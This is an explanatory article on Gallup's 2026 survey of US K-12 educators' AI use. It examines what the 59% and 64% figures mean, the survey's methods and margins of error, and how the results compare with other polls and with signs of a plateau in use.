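# Gallup's 2026 finding that 59% of US K-12 educators used AI tools

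## What did Gallup find about educators and AI in October 2026?

On October 14, 2026, the American polling company Gallup reported that 59% of US K-12 educators had used artificial intelligence (AI) tools during the 2025-26 school year. Among those users, 64% said the tools had freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026).

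K-12 is American shorthand for schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18. Nearly 4 million adults teach in K-12 classrooms and about 50 million students attend them, according to Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow*, an earlier report on the profession. One percentage point of those teachers is about 40,000 people, so it matters which group a percentage refers to. The 59% is a share of all the educators surveyed, while the 64% is a share of only those who use AI.

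### A survey about mattering

The AI figures come from a study of whether educators feel they matter, meaning that other people value them and that they add something of value to others. Gallup worked on the report, *The Mattering Gap Among K-12 Educators*, with The Mattering Institute and the Walton Family Foundation, a charity created by the family behind the retailer Walmart. AI was a small part of the study, and Gallup then wrote up the AI results in a separate article. Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Educator Research*, the web page that introduces the report, gives three headline results, none of which mentions AI. The foundation published two summaries on the same day, both listed on its *Teachers* page, about feeling valued, burnout and plans to stay in education.

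The foundation sponsors a series of Gallup studies called Teaching for Tomorrow. An Arkansas edition, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), describes the series as a multiyear study of elementary, middle and high school teachers that began in 2025. Earlier releases covered shortages of classroom materials, unrealistic expectations of teachers and, twice, AI. The Mattering Institute is a newer partner. Its *Meet the Team* page identifies its founder as Jennifer Breheny Wallace, a journalist who wrote a book on mattering.

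Two of these partners have a stake in the subject. The Mattering Institute offers organisations audits and training in mattering. The Walton Family Foundation funds school programmes, and had more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics as of May 2026. In August 2025 it published an article titled *How AI Helps Teachers Build Capacity and Reinvest in Students*, which is fairly close to what the October 2026 survey later found. These interests are a reason to look closely at what Gallup asked, though they aren't evidence that anyone bent the results.

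The question was unusual for a survey about AI. Gallup had earlier asked teachers how many hours AI saved them, but this time it asked about time for the parts of the job that matter most to them, a phrase that probably draws on the report's main theme. A teacher who saves twenty minutes a week on worksheets and spends them with a child who is struggling to read might honestly report a lot more time for what matters, while a colleague who saves three hours of paperwork but loses them to extra meetings might report no effect. The 64% therefore cannot be converted into hours, and each respondent decided for themselves what "matters most" meant.

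### Who answered, and what counted as AI

Gallup surveyed 1,952 K-12 educators on the Gallup Panel between July 28 and August 14, 2026, according to *AI Gave Teachers Time Back. Who Gets to Keep It?* (Utecht, 2026), an essay by a consultant who works with schools on technology and leadership.

Gallup's panel is a standing group of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires from time to time. Gallup recruits them by random selection and does not let volunteers sign up, which pollsters call a "probability-based" panel. Members get the AI questions whether or not the subject interests them, while an open online poll about AI in schools would attract people with strong feelings about AI, for or against. Chance still affects who ends up in the sample, so a figure like 59% carries a margin of error of at least a couple of percentage points.

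Given the dates, most respondents were on summer break or just back from it, and were recalling a school year that had ended some weeks before.

Gallup called these people "educators", but used "teachers" in the headline of its article. A figure for "educators" may include people who are not classroom teachers. In Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, "K-12 educators" included school and district leaders, curriculum specialists and other staff, and only 626 of the 1,019 educators were classroom teachers. Gallup (2026), a survey from earlier in the same year, covered only teachers, all 2,069 of them in public schools.

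The term "AI tools" is also broad. Utecht mentions chatbots and adaptive learning systems as examples. Chatbots, of which ChatGPT is the best known, reply in ordinary language to what the user types. A teacher might ask one for ten quiz questions on photosynthesis or a simpler version of a reading passage. Adaptive learning systems change a student's exercises according to the student's answers, so a child who keeps getting fractions wrong gets more fraction problems, or easier ones. A report by the Californian television station KEYT, which draws on a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, gives i-Ready and Khan Academy as examples.

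Teachers typically use chatbots for some of their own writing and preparation, whereas adaptive systems are used mostly by students and show the teacher how each one is doing. Schools also had adaptive software for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If respondents took the definition literally, a teacher whose class spends half an hour on i-Ready every Tuesday counts among the 59% even if that teacher has never opened a chatbot. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of educators who use ChatGPT or something like it. It also includes people who tried a tool a few times in September along with those who rely on one every morning.

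### How much more time

Gallup's summary gives the 64% as a single number, while Utecht gives the percentage of AI users who chose each of the four answers. His figures are consistent with Gallup's, since the two positive answers add up to 64% and all four add up to 100%. The right-hand column below shows each answer as a share of all educators, calculated by multiplying the percentage of AI users by 0.59.

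| Answer | Share of AI users | Share of all educators |
|---|---|---|
| A lot more time | 13% | about 8% |
| Somewhat more time | 51% | about 30% |
| No effect | 29% | about 17% |
| Less time | 7% | about 4% |
| Did not use AI tools | not asked of this group | 41% |

Of the AI users who noticed any change in their time, nine in ten said they had gained some (64 out of 71). The gains look modest, since four in five of those who gained time chose "somewhat" and only about one in eight AI users reported "a lot more time". "Somewhat" could mean anything from a few minutes a week to several hours.

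Some of the 29% who saw no effect may hardly have used the tools. Others may have saved time on a first draft, then spent it checking for mistakes, or saved time that their school promptly filled with something else. The breakdown doesn't separate these cases, which call for different remedies.

The 7% who lost time are only about 80 people in this sample. Utecht suggests that tools can create work if they are poorly designed or teachers aren't trained to use them. That is plausible, but he bases it on his own experience with schools and has no survey data to support it.

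### 64% of whom?

Gallup found that 64% of the educators who used AI tools gained time from them. People often repeat the figure as if it applied to all teachers.

Gallup found that 59% of educators used AI tools during the year, and 64% of those users said they had gained time for what matters most to them. These users make up about 38% of all educators (0.59 × 0.64 = 0.378), and rounding in Gallup's percentages changes that result by less than one percentage point. In a group of 100 educators that matched the survey, about 38 would say they had gained time, including about 8 who had gained a lot. About 17 would have noticed no difference, 4 would have lost time, and 41 would not have used the tools.

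So the misreading inflates the result by 26 percentage points and turns a minority into a majority. Most AI users said they gained time, but most educators did not report a gain, mainly because two in five had not used AI at all. The 38% is more useful to a school district that wants to know how far AI has already eased its staff's work, while the 64% is more relevant to a teacher who is thinking about trying the tools.

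The 64% who gained time were all AI users, and the remaining 41% of educators may not gain time at the same rate if they took it up. Many users presumably started because they expected AI to help, or because their work involves a lot of the drafting and rewriting that chatbots do well. A kindergarten teacher or a gym teacher may have much less of that work. On the other hand, some users probably had little choice because their district bought the software and told them to use it. On balance, the 64% is more likely to overstate than to understate the share of non-users who would gain time, but the published answers don't settle the question.

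Figures of around 60% and 64% also appear in the series' June 2025 report on AI. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for their work in the 2024-25 school year, and that 64% of those users saw higher quality in the changes they made to student materials. The 64% in the October 2026 release is about time.

### Use by age

Utecht reports that use of AI tools was highest among educators aged 40 to 49, at 67%, and lowest among those aged 60 and older, at 46%. Educators under 40 were therefore less likely to use AI tools than those in their forties.

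These age results contrast with the June 2025 report, in which Gallup found heavier use among early-career teachers, at 69%. Both results can be right, because many people enter teaching from another job in their thirties or forties, so career stage doesn't always match age. The surveys also covered different school years and possibly different kinds of staff. The gap of 21 percentage points between educators in their forties and those over sixty is large enough to take seriously. Differences between neighbouring age groups need more caution, as each group contains only a fraction of the 1,952 respondents.

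These differences are in who used AI, and they don't show whether older users saved more or less time with it than younger ones. Even in a group where few people use AI, those who do could still benefit a lot.

### What kind of evidence this is

All of these figures are self-reported. Self-reports are fairly reliable for whether someone used an AI tool at all, though the main risks are that people forget or don't recognise a product as AI. The question about time is much harder to answer. Utecht, who is enthusiastic about the result, concedes that feeling one has more time is different from what a time study would measure. In a time study, teachers or an observer would record tasks as they happened.

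Besides remembering the year accurately, respondents have to imagine how it would have gone without AI to judge whether AI gave them more time. Someone who had an easier class in 2025-26, or one fewer meeting each week, could sincerely but wrongly credit AI with the extra time. The opposite mistake is also possible if a school added new duties that year, because teachers could overlook time that AI did save.

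Researchers deal with this problem by running a randomised trial. They might recruit 200 teachers and randomly assign 100 of them to use an AI tool while the rest carry on as before. The two groups should then be similar in experience, enthusiasm and workload, apart from chance differences. If the teachers with the tool spend fewer hours on preparation, or if their students learn more or less than the others, the researchers can attribute the difference to the tool. Gallup's survey has no such comparison group. Randomised trials of AI in teaching are still scarce. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a trial she covered in July 2026 as one of the first.

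## How precise is the 59% figure, and whom does it describe?

Gallup drew its 1,952 educators from the Gallup Panel, which has about 100,000 members. Sampling error gives the 59% figure a margin of error of two or three percentage points. That margin doesn't account for who declined to take part, how "educators" was defined or how the question was worded, each of which could shift the figure by just as much.

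### How an educator ends up in the sample

According to its methodology page, Gallup finds potential panel members by dialling random telephone numbers and writing to randomly chosen addresses. It tells members that even their friends can join only if Gallup happens to select them too. This rule lets Gallup calculate how likely each member was to be invited. Gallup needs that probability to work out how many people each respondent stands for. In an opt-in panel, where people can sign up on their own, the probability is unknown.

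About 10% of the people Gallup tries to recruit to its panel join, according to its technical answers about the panel (Gallup, 2022). About 40% of members who receive a typical 15-minute survey complete it within a week. So out of 100 people chosen at random for recruitment, about four would answer any particular survey, and somewhat fewer once members start dropping out. Members under 30, those with no education beyond high school, and Black and Hispanic members leave at higher rates than others.

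A response rate that low biases the result only if the educators who answered differ in their AI use from those who didn't. Suppose 40% of the educators Gallup invited replied, and 59% of those who replied had used AI, but only 54% of the rest had. The true figure for everyone invited would be 56% (0.4 × 59 + 0.6 × 54), three points below the published one. A bigger sample with the same pattern of nonresponse would be wrong by the same three points.

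It's hard to say whether such an error would raise or lower the 59% figure. People who are comfortable online may be more likely both to answer an emailed survey and to try a chatbot, which would raise it. But heavy AI users might also be the busiest educators and the least willing to fill out a questionnaire in August, which would lower it.

### What weighting can repair

Pollsters adjust for uneven participation by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Gallup starts with a base weight, which corrects for unequal chances of selection. For example, it sends some of its recruitment letters to households that probably include a young or Hispanic adult. People in those households were more likely to be selected, so each of them counts for less.

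Gallup then adjusts most Gallup Panel studies a second time, for non-response. If people under 30 make up 15% of the population but only 10% of the sample, Gallup counts each respondent under 30 as one and a half people. It corrects for gender, education, ethnicity and region in the same way, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of these traits at once, a procedure called raking.

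For a survey of the general public, the targets come from the government's Current Population Survey of US adults. Those targets would be wrong for educators, nearly all of whom have degrees and most of whom are women. Gallup needs to know the demographic make-up of educators, which is feasible for public-school teachers but much harder if "educators" includes everyone from principals to classroom aides. Gallup typically skips the second adjustment for groups whose make-up it doesn't know, although it decides study by study. If it skipped that adjustment here, nothing corrected the sample for problems such as a shortage of young respondents.

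Even good weights correct only for differences in the traits they use. For example, two English teachers in Ohio may both be 45-year-old women, but one enjoys new software and answers every survey while the other does neither. Weighting uses the first teacher's answers to represent both, but those answers are a poor guide to the second teacher's use of AI.

### Working out the margin of error

The standard formula for the margin of error of a percentage is

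margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the percentage written as a decimal and n is the number of people who answered. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If Gallup could draw many random samples of the same size, about 19 in 20 of them would give a result within that distance of the true figure.

For the 59%, p is 0.59 and n is 1,952, which gives a margin of 2.2 points, or a range from about 57% to 61%. The 64% has a wider margin of 2.8 points, or a range from about 61% to 67%, because only the roughly 1,150 AI users (0.59 × 1,952) answered that question.

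Both calculations assume that every respondent counts equally. When some count more than others, the result is less precise because chance variation among the heavily weighted respondents affects it more. Statisticians express this loss as the design effect. If weighting is the only cause, they can approximate it as 1 plus the variance of the weights, after scaling the weights to average 1. Suppose half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The variance is 0.25 and the design effect is 1.25, so 1,952 respondents give about as much precision as 1,560 equally weighted ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so in this case it grows by about 12%.

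Surveying more than one member of a household can increase the design effect, because two married teachers who discuss ChatGPT with each other provide less information than two strangers. Gallup usually limits a survey to one adult per household when this is a concern.

Two other surveys suggest how large the design effect might be. *New Survey Reveals Teachers' Concerns About College and Career Readiness Among Students* (Walton Family Foundation, April 2025) gives a margin of error of 2.3 points for 1,989 public-school teachers, which implies a design effect of only about 1.1. A telephone poll of 1,200 adults that August had a margin of 4 points (Gallup, 2026), which implies a design effect of about 2. Because Gallup rounded that margin, the true design effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. A sample of educators is more uniform than a sample of all adults, so the lower figure is probably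 the better guide, but the table covers the whole range.

| Design effect | Equivalent number of equally weighted respondents | Margin for the 59% | Margin for the 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no loss) | 1,952 | ±2.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| 1.1 | about 1,775 | ±2.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| 1.5 | about 1,300 | ±2.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| 2.0 | about 975 | ±3.1 points | ±3.9 points |

These are estimates, and Gallup's own margin for the survey should take precedence over them, since Gallup knows the actual weights.

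None of these margins is large enough to change the main results. Even with a design effect of 2, a majority of educators used AI and a majority of those users reported gaining time. The share of all educators who both used AI and gained time is 38%, with a margin of two to three points, so it is well below half. But chance alone could easily explain a small difference, such as a rise to 61% in next year's survey.

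The margins of error are even wider for age groups. Assuming, as a guess, that a quarter of the respondents were in their forties and a tenth were 60 or older, the margins would be about 4 points for the first group's 67% and 7 points for the second's 46%, before accounting for any design effect. The 21-point gap between the groups would be much larger than these margins.

### Who counts as an educator?

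Gallup keeps a profile of each panel member, including occupation, and uses these profiles to find people in small groups. It could reach educators this way, but the profiles alone don't show whether those educators included school librarians, assistant principals or teachers at Catholic schools.

Some evidence suggests that "educators" meant only teachers. Gallup's web page about the research describes the project as a study of K-12 teachers, then uses "educators" without defining it. Gallup (2024), a paper on why teachers quit, uses the two words interchangeably. The Walton Family Foundation's April 2025 release referred to "high school educators," although everyone in that survey was a teacher. However, the foundation's headline for the October 2026 results used "staff," which fits a wider group better.

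The sample size may also reflect a broad definition of "educators". Nearly 4 million of roughly 270 million American adults are teachers, or about 1.5%, so a panel of 100,000 people that mirrored the country would contain around 1,500 teachers. At a response rate of 40%, about 600 of them would answer, but Gallup got 1,952 responses. The panel may well have more than its share of teachers, because people with less education drop out faster, and a survey open for 18 days will collect more answers than one that closes after a week. But a threefold difference is a lot for these effects alone to explain, and a broad definition would help explain it. Gallup may also have added people from outside the panel. It occasionally does this for small groups, but it says it always discloses this, and Utecht's account mentions only the panel.

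If the sample included staff other than classroom teachers, the figure for teachers alone could differ from 59%. Suppose these staff made up a fifth of respondents, which is close to the share that THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports for a 2026 poll of "educators" by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials. If they were mostly administrators and 75% of them used AI, the figure for teachers would be 55%. If they were mostly aides and only 43% used it, the figure for teachers would be 63%. These usage rates are invented, but the resulting range is wider than the margin of error allows. The 59% figure is accurate for educators, but applying it to teachers alone is a guess until the definition of "educator" is clear.

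Private schools probably make less difference. Gallup recruits people at home rather than through their employers, so the panel must include some private-school staff, who count toward the 59% unless Gallup screened them out. If they made up a tenth of the sample and their rate of AI use was ten points lower than that of public-school staff, the public-school figure would be 60%.

### What counts as using AI

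The full wording of the previous year's question is available. For Gallup's *Unlocking Six Weeks a Year With AI* (June 2025), a report in the same series, teachers answered yes or no to whether they had used AI tools in their jobs that school year. The question listed chatbots, adaptive learning systems and "other interactive AI platforms", and gave three example uses in brackets: preparing to teach, making learning materials or assessments, and grading or giving feedback.

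Gallup probably asked the same question in 2026 with the year changed. Utecht mentions chatbots and adaptive learning systems in the same order. The opening line of Gallup's article, which Targeted News Service reposted, also refers to using AI tools for work.

Under that wording, a single use in the year counts the same as daily use. In 2025, Gallup counted 60% of teachers as users, but only 32% used AI at least weekly. The other 28%, nearly half of the users, used it less often. Similarly, the 80% counted as users in the TPT poll included 22% who had tried AI once or twice. Regular use may have become more common since 2025, but a yes-or-no question can't show that, because a teacher who moves from monthly to daily use gives the same answer both times.

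Some educators who use AI tools may also answer no because they don't think of them as AI. RAND's 2023 study counted even virtual learning platforms like Google Classroom as AI tools, according to KEYT. Teachers who use i-Ready may think of it as the reading program, and the examples in Gallup's question, which all concern the teacher's own preparation and marking, are unlikely to make them think of it as AI. Two colleagues with the same software could therefore truthfully give opposite answers. People may also overlook AI features added to products they have used for years, such as a search engine that now puts a written answer above its links. These omissions would make the 59% too low as a measure of contact with AI, though the figure could still be too high as a measure of deliberate or regular use.

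Respondents may also have misremembered whether or when they used AI. The 2025 survey took place in April, while school was in session, but the 2026 one ran from late July to mid-August. A respondent who had tried a chatbot once in September 2025 could have forgotten it almost a year later. Respondents can also place an event in the wrong period, which survey researchers call telescoping. Someone who planned lessons with AI in the first week of August 2026 might say yes about "last school year", especially as some districts had already started the new one by the time the survey closed. These errors would mostly affect answers from occasional users rather than regular ones, and occasional users may be a large part of the total.

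### A question without a baseline

Gallup asked about time more specifically in 2025 than in 2026. For each task teachers used AI for at least monthly, it asked whether AI saved time, took more time or had no effect. It also asked weekly users to estimate how many hours a week AI saved them or added to their workload. These answers were still self-reports, but a researcher could check an estimate in hours against a diary or computer log and has no comparable way to check "somewhat more time."

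The 2026 question had no baseline either, so teachers in very different situations might both choose "somewhat more time". A special-education teacher who already spends most of the day with students can gain little time for what matters, while a colleague with heavy paperwork could double a very small amount of that time and still have less of it.

The answer options may have led more people to report a gain. Utecht describes two options for a gain, "a lot" and "somewhat", but only one for a loss. If respondents saw exactly these options, the scale was weighted towards gains, and people who are unsure tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale. This problem disappears if Gallup offered two grades of loss and merged them afterwards. Utecht also adds "such as working with students" when describing the parts of teaching that matter most. He may have added those words himself, but if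 they were in the question, respondents could tell which answer was the admirable one. The question's position could have had a similar effect in a survey about mattering, since someone who has just answered several items about helping students is likely to have students in mind.

If the 2025 pattern still held in 2026, about 47% of AI users used it less than weekly, yet only 36% of users reported no gain in time. At least a tenth of users would then have used AI less than once a week and still felt it had given them more time for what matters. This is possible, since one well-timed use can save a whole evening during report-card season, but it suggests that some of the gains were small or that some respondents were expressing general approval of AI.

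### Does it matter who paid?

The Walton Family Foundation, which pays for the surveys, has strong views on how American schools should change. Critics had objected to this arrangement before the October release. The Big Education Ape blog post *NOTHING SAYS 'WE CARE ABOUT TEACHERS' LIKE A GALLUP POLL* (2026) contrasted the foundation's surveys of teachers with those of a teachers' union and argued that the picture of schools depends on who funds the survey. The post is a polemic and offers no evidence of tampering, but its concern is reasonable because a sponsor can shape what the public learns by choosing the topics, without altering any answers.

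Random recruitment addresses part of the concern because the foundation couldn't fill the sample with AI enthusiasts. Gallup had already recruited the panel for surveys on subjects from shopping to politics. Gallup also tells panel members that it is committed to unbiased reporting and doesn't work with partisan organisations or advocacy groups. This is Gallup's own account, but the company has a commercial reason to live up to it, since clients pay for its reputation.

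Publishing the exact wording also helps, because readers can judge for themselves whether a question was loaded. The 2025 usage question reads as neutral, if broad. But neither safeguard covers questions that nobody asked. A teachers' union with the same budget might have asked whether schools had used AI to justify larger classes, or how long staff spent correcting what the tools produced. Even with the same panel and equally fair wording, that survey would leave a very different impression.

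The 2025 report is an example of this kind of choice. Its stated aims were to learn how teachers use AI and whether it might save time, relieve burnout or help with student achievement and engagement. Most of these are possible benefits. The "six weeks" in its title applies only to weekly users, who were about a third of teachers. The Walton Family Foundation later built a web page, *Six Weeks*, around the figure, with the subtitle "Giving Teachers Time Back with AI".

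However, the series has also included findings unfavourable to AI and to schools. In the same 2025 report, only 40% of teachers favoured the use of AI in K-12 schools, and 28% opposed it. Gallup's *Closing the Expectations Gap* (2026), which the foundation also sponsored, argued that unrealistic job expectations were hurting the teaching workforce. The October 2026 survey also let AI users report that they had lost time by using the tools, and 7% did.

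## Do other surveys agree, and is teachers' use of AI still growing?

Some surveys of American teachers and school staff from 2025 and 2026 found that the share who use AI was close to Gallup's 59%, while others found it was around 85%.

In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll for the public broadcaster NPR, 62% of teachers said they had used AI for their work. The EdWeek Research Center, part of the newspaper *Education Week*, found 61% in 2025 (Langreo, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*, 2026). *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the digital civil rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found a higher share, 85%. Morning Consult's survey for IBM found 84%. The oldest figures are from RAND, whose *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* covers autumn 2023 and whose follow-up covers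 the full 2023-24 school year.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Autumn 2023 | 1,020 public-school teachers | Regular use of AI tools in teaching | Use at the time | 18% |
| RAND follow-up | 2023-24 | English, math and science teachers | AI tools for planning or teaching | 2023-24 school year | 25% |
| Gallup | March-April 2025 | 2,232 public-school teachers | Any AI tool for work or teaching | 2024-25 school year | 60% |
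| Laird and colleagues (CDT) | June-August 2025 | 806 public-school teachers, grades 6-12 | At least one item on a list of uses in class | 2024-25 school year | 85% |
| EdWeek Research Center (Langreo) | July 2025 | Teachers | Using AI "a little", "some" or "a lot" | Use at the time | 61% |
| Ipsos for NPR | April-May 2026 | 545 teachers | AI to help with any work or tasks as a teacher | Any time | 62% |
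| Morning Consult for IBM | July 2026 | 1,019 educators, 626 of them classroom teachers | Experience using AI tools | Apparently any time | 84% |
| Brenan (Gallup) | July-August 2026 | 1,952 educators | AI tools | 2025-26 school year | 59% |

The EdWeek Research Center returned to the subject in November 2026 and found no growth over the past year.

### Why some surveys find 85%

The way Laird and colleagues counted users probably explains much of CDT's 85%. They asked teachers about a list of ways to use AI in class, including curriculum development, grading, adaptive testing and remote proctoring (software that watches students during an online exam), and counted anyone who reported at least one. Gallup asked about the same school year, but began with a single yes-or-no question and asked about specific tasks only if the teacher said yes. A teacher who doesn't think of adaptive software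 as AI would answer no to Gallup, but could recognise "adaptive testing" on CDT's list.

In the CDT survey, 15% of teachers reported no use of AI and 32% reported two uses or fewer, so about 17% counted as users because of only one or two items on that list. If all of them had answered no to a general question like Gallup's, CDT's figure would have been 68%. This group's effect would be smaller than that, since some of them would surely have said yes. In addition, 24% of teachers told CDT that a tool they already had was automatically given AI features, which gave them a use to report that they hadn't chosen.

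The list can't explain the whole gap, though, because Ipsos showed AI users a list too. Of those users, 15% ticked grading or written feedback, which is about 9% of all teachers. In the CDT survey, 45% had used AI grading tools. Both surveys counted even rare use, so that doesn't explain the difference either. One guess is that CDT's respondents counted any software that marks a multiple-choice quiz, and another is that its sample contained more AI enthusiasts.

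CDT also surveyed only teachers of grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), where AI use tends to be higher. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 66% of high-school teachers had used AI, compared with 60% of all teachers. Even if middle-school teachers matched the high-school rate, the difference in grades would account for only 6 points of the 25-point gap.

The 85% covers only teachers' use of AI in class, not personal use such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. Laird and colleagues explain this in a footnote, but the figure is easy to misread because their table puts it next to totals for students and parents that do include personal use.

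Morning Consult's 84% may include many educators who used AI only for personal purposes. Morning Consult compared educators' experience with AI tools to that of parents, 65% of whom had some. Most parents don't work in schools, so the measure presumably wasn't about school work. In CDT's survey, 75% of parents had used AI for some purpose, but only 37% had used it for work or school. If educators are similar, a question about any use will give a much higher figure than one about lesson plans and worksheets. Morning Consult's report also lists 975 of its 1,019 educators (96% before weighting) as having "used AI", so it seems to contain two definitions of use, and it's unclear how they differ.

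Another difference is that Morning Consult included principals, district leaders and specialists. In 2023-24, nearly 60% of the principals RAND surveyed used AI for their work, compared with 25% of the teachers. Including other educators could therefore raise the total, but it can't explain the 84% by itself. Classroom teachers made up 61% of Morning Consult's sample. If 62% of them used AI, as in the Ipsos poll, and all the other educators did too, the total would be only about 77% (0.61 × 62 + 0.39 × 100). CDT surveyed only teachers, so the definition of "educator" doesn't affect its result.

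The period each survey asked about seems to make little difference. Ipsos set no time limit, so a teacher who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would count. Yet its figure is only three points above Gallup's, which is within Ipsos's five-point margin of error. CDT and Gallup asked about the same school year in 2025, so the period can't explain the gap between their figures.

It's harder to judge the effect of how each pollster found its respondents. Gallup and Ipsos both used probability-based panels, whose members are recruited at random, and got similar results. CDT describes its survey as nationally representative and ran it online, according to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, but neither fact shows whether respondents were recruited at random. Morning Consult mentions online interviews and weighting but not random recruitment. If either survey relied on people who volunteered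 to answer online questionnaires, its respondents were probably more comfortable with new software than most teachers, which would fit the pattern in the results. But the Gallup and Ipsos surveys also had narrower questions, so the results don't show which difference matters more.

A poll by the teaching-materials marketplace TPT put use at 80%, but it is even less comparable because its 11,500 respondents came from around the world, as THE Journal reported.

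About 60% is the better estimate of the share of teachers who knowingly use AI in their own work. Three organisations asked different questions and got results within three points of each other, and at least two of them recruited at random. The 85% is more useful as a rough estimate of the share of teachers of older students who have some AI-driven software in their classrooms, including software they may not call AI.

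### From 18% to 60%

RAND found that 18% of teachers were using AI regularly in autumn 2023. Another 15% had tried it but did not use it regularly, according to Education Week (2024). Gallup counts anyone who used AI even once in a school year, so its 60% in spring 2025 is more comparable to RAND's combined 33% than to the 18%. On that comparison, use nearly doubled in about a year and a half. Comparing 60% with 18% would wrongly suggest that use more than tripled.

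The EdWeek Research Center's surveys show a similar trend. In December 2023, 34% of teachers used AI at least a little. The share was 32% in 2024 and 61% by July 2025, according to Langreo and Education Week (2026). RAND also reported that teachers' use of AI rose by at least 15 percentage points over one to two years. Most of the growth therefore seems to have happened between 2024 and mid-2025.

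The education specialists whom Langreo interviewed gave three main explanations for the jump. Schools were training more teachers. By autumn 2025, 50% had attended at least one session on AI, up from 29% in early 2024. Companies such as Google, Canva and Kahoot! had also built AI into products that teachers already used. And overworked teachers were looking for help with planning and feedback. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. The training figures are especially hard to interpret because teachers who already use AI may be more likely to sign up.

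### Did growth stop after 2025?

Gallup has published three similar figures: 60% in June 2025, "six in 10" in May 2026 and 59% in October 2026. These come from only two surveys, so they are not three separate measurements showing that use is flat.

The May figure repeats one Gallup published in June 2025. Gallup surveyed 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026 about expectations and guidance, but the full report's footnote to "six in 10" leads back to Ash's June 2025 article, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, also credits the figure to "prior research". Gallup's press release, *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026), is easier to misread because it gives the figure in the same sentence as results from "this latest survey", without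 mentioning its age. A journalist working from the release alone could reasonably report it as new.

That leaves a fall from 60% to 59%. A difference between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because chance can push one result up and the other down. To find it, statisticians square the two margins, add them and take the square root. Gallup gives a margin of 2.5 points for 2025, including the effect of weighting. The 2026 sample was smaller, so if weighting had a similar effect, its margin was about 2.7 points. The result is

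√(2.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.7 points

If weighting reduced the precision of the 2026 survey more than this, the margin of error could be as high as 4 points. A one-point fall is well within the margin of error. The data are compatible with a true fall of four points, a true rise of two, or no change. Rounding adds a little more doubt, since a drop from 60% to 59% could be almost two points or almost none.

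The margin is still narrow enough that a rise of ten points would almost certainly have shown up if the two surveys had measured the same thing in the same population.

But the 2025 and 2026 surveys sampled different populations. In 2025 Gallup drew its respondents from the RAND American Teacher Panel, a probability-based panel of public-school teachers, and weighted them to match national data on characteristics such as school level, student poverty and years of teaching experience. In 2026 it used its own general-population panel and reported on "educators". Depending on how many aides or administrators that group included, teachers' use could have risen or fallen by several points while the published figure stayed the same.

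The surveys also took place at different points in the school year. Teachers who answered in March or April 2025 had about two months of school left, so anyone who first tried AI that May wasn't counted as a user. The 2026 respondents looked back on a complete year, which should have made the 2026 figure slightly higher, although some may have forgotten a single use from the previous autumn.

Gallup surveyed the same teacher panel about AI in February 2026. Repeating the 2025 question then would have shown whether teachers' use was still growing, but Gallup's report cites the 2025 figure instead.

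### The EdWeek plateau

The best evidence of a plateau comes from outside Gallup. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, November 25, 2026) reported that educators' use had held steady over the previous year in the EdWeek Research Center's surveys. The center has tracked teachers' use since 2023, so the result doesn't come from comparing different pollsters. Its surveys also showed the earlier jump from 32% to 61%, which suggests they would have detected another large one. The Ipsos poll is also consistent with a plateau, since its 62% in spring 2026 is close to what Gallup and EdWeek had found a year earlier, though a sample of 545 could easily miss a change of a few points.

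One likely reason for the plateau is that many of the remaining non-users don't want to start. When 61% of teachers used AI in 2025, another 21%, more than half of the non-users, said they had never used it and didn't plan to. That left only about 18% of teachers as likely new users, so use could not have risen above 79% unless some of the 21% changed their minds. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, a nonprofit that trains teachers, told Langreo she wanted to know whether those 21% lacked access, objected on principle or taught grades where AI seemed of little use. A district could fix a lack of access by buying software, but that wouldn't help a kindergarten teacher who sees no need for it.

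Many teachers are also lukewarm about learning more. When the EdWeek Research Center asked 651 teachers in February and March 2026 how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, 13% said "not at all" and 24% said "slightly" (Education Week, 2026). Lack of training may be another obstacle. In a separate survey, 44% of teachers, principals and district leaders had received no training on AI for their work (Education Week, 2026). Both findings are consistent with the plateau, but neither survey tested whether reluctance or lack of training caused it.

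There are two reasons not to treat 60% as a ceiling. First, growth has seemed to stop before. EdWeek's figure slipped from 34% to 32% between 2023 and 2024, and Meyer, who writes an education newsletter, titled a post *Education Week: Teacher AI Use Hasn't Budged in a Year*. The share then nearly doubled. Second, another change as big as Google adding AI to its classroom products could start a new rise, particularly among teachers who don't object to AI but haven't sought it out.

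The other reason is that at least one survey still shows strong growth. HMH's *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past* (2026) reports that 80% of educators make AI part of their workflow, up from 67% in 2025 and 10% in 2023. HMH, a publisher of school materials, surveyed 1,200 educators. If its 2025 sample was about as large, the 13-point rise since 2025 is far too big to be due to chance.

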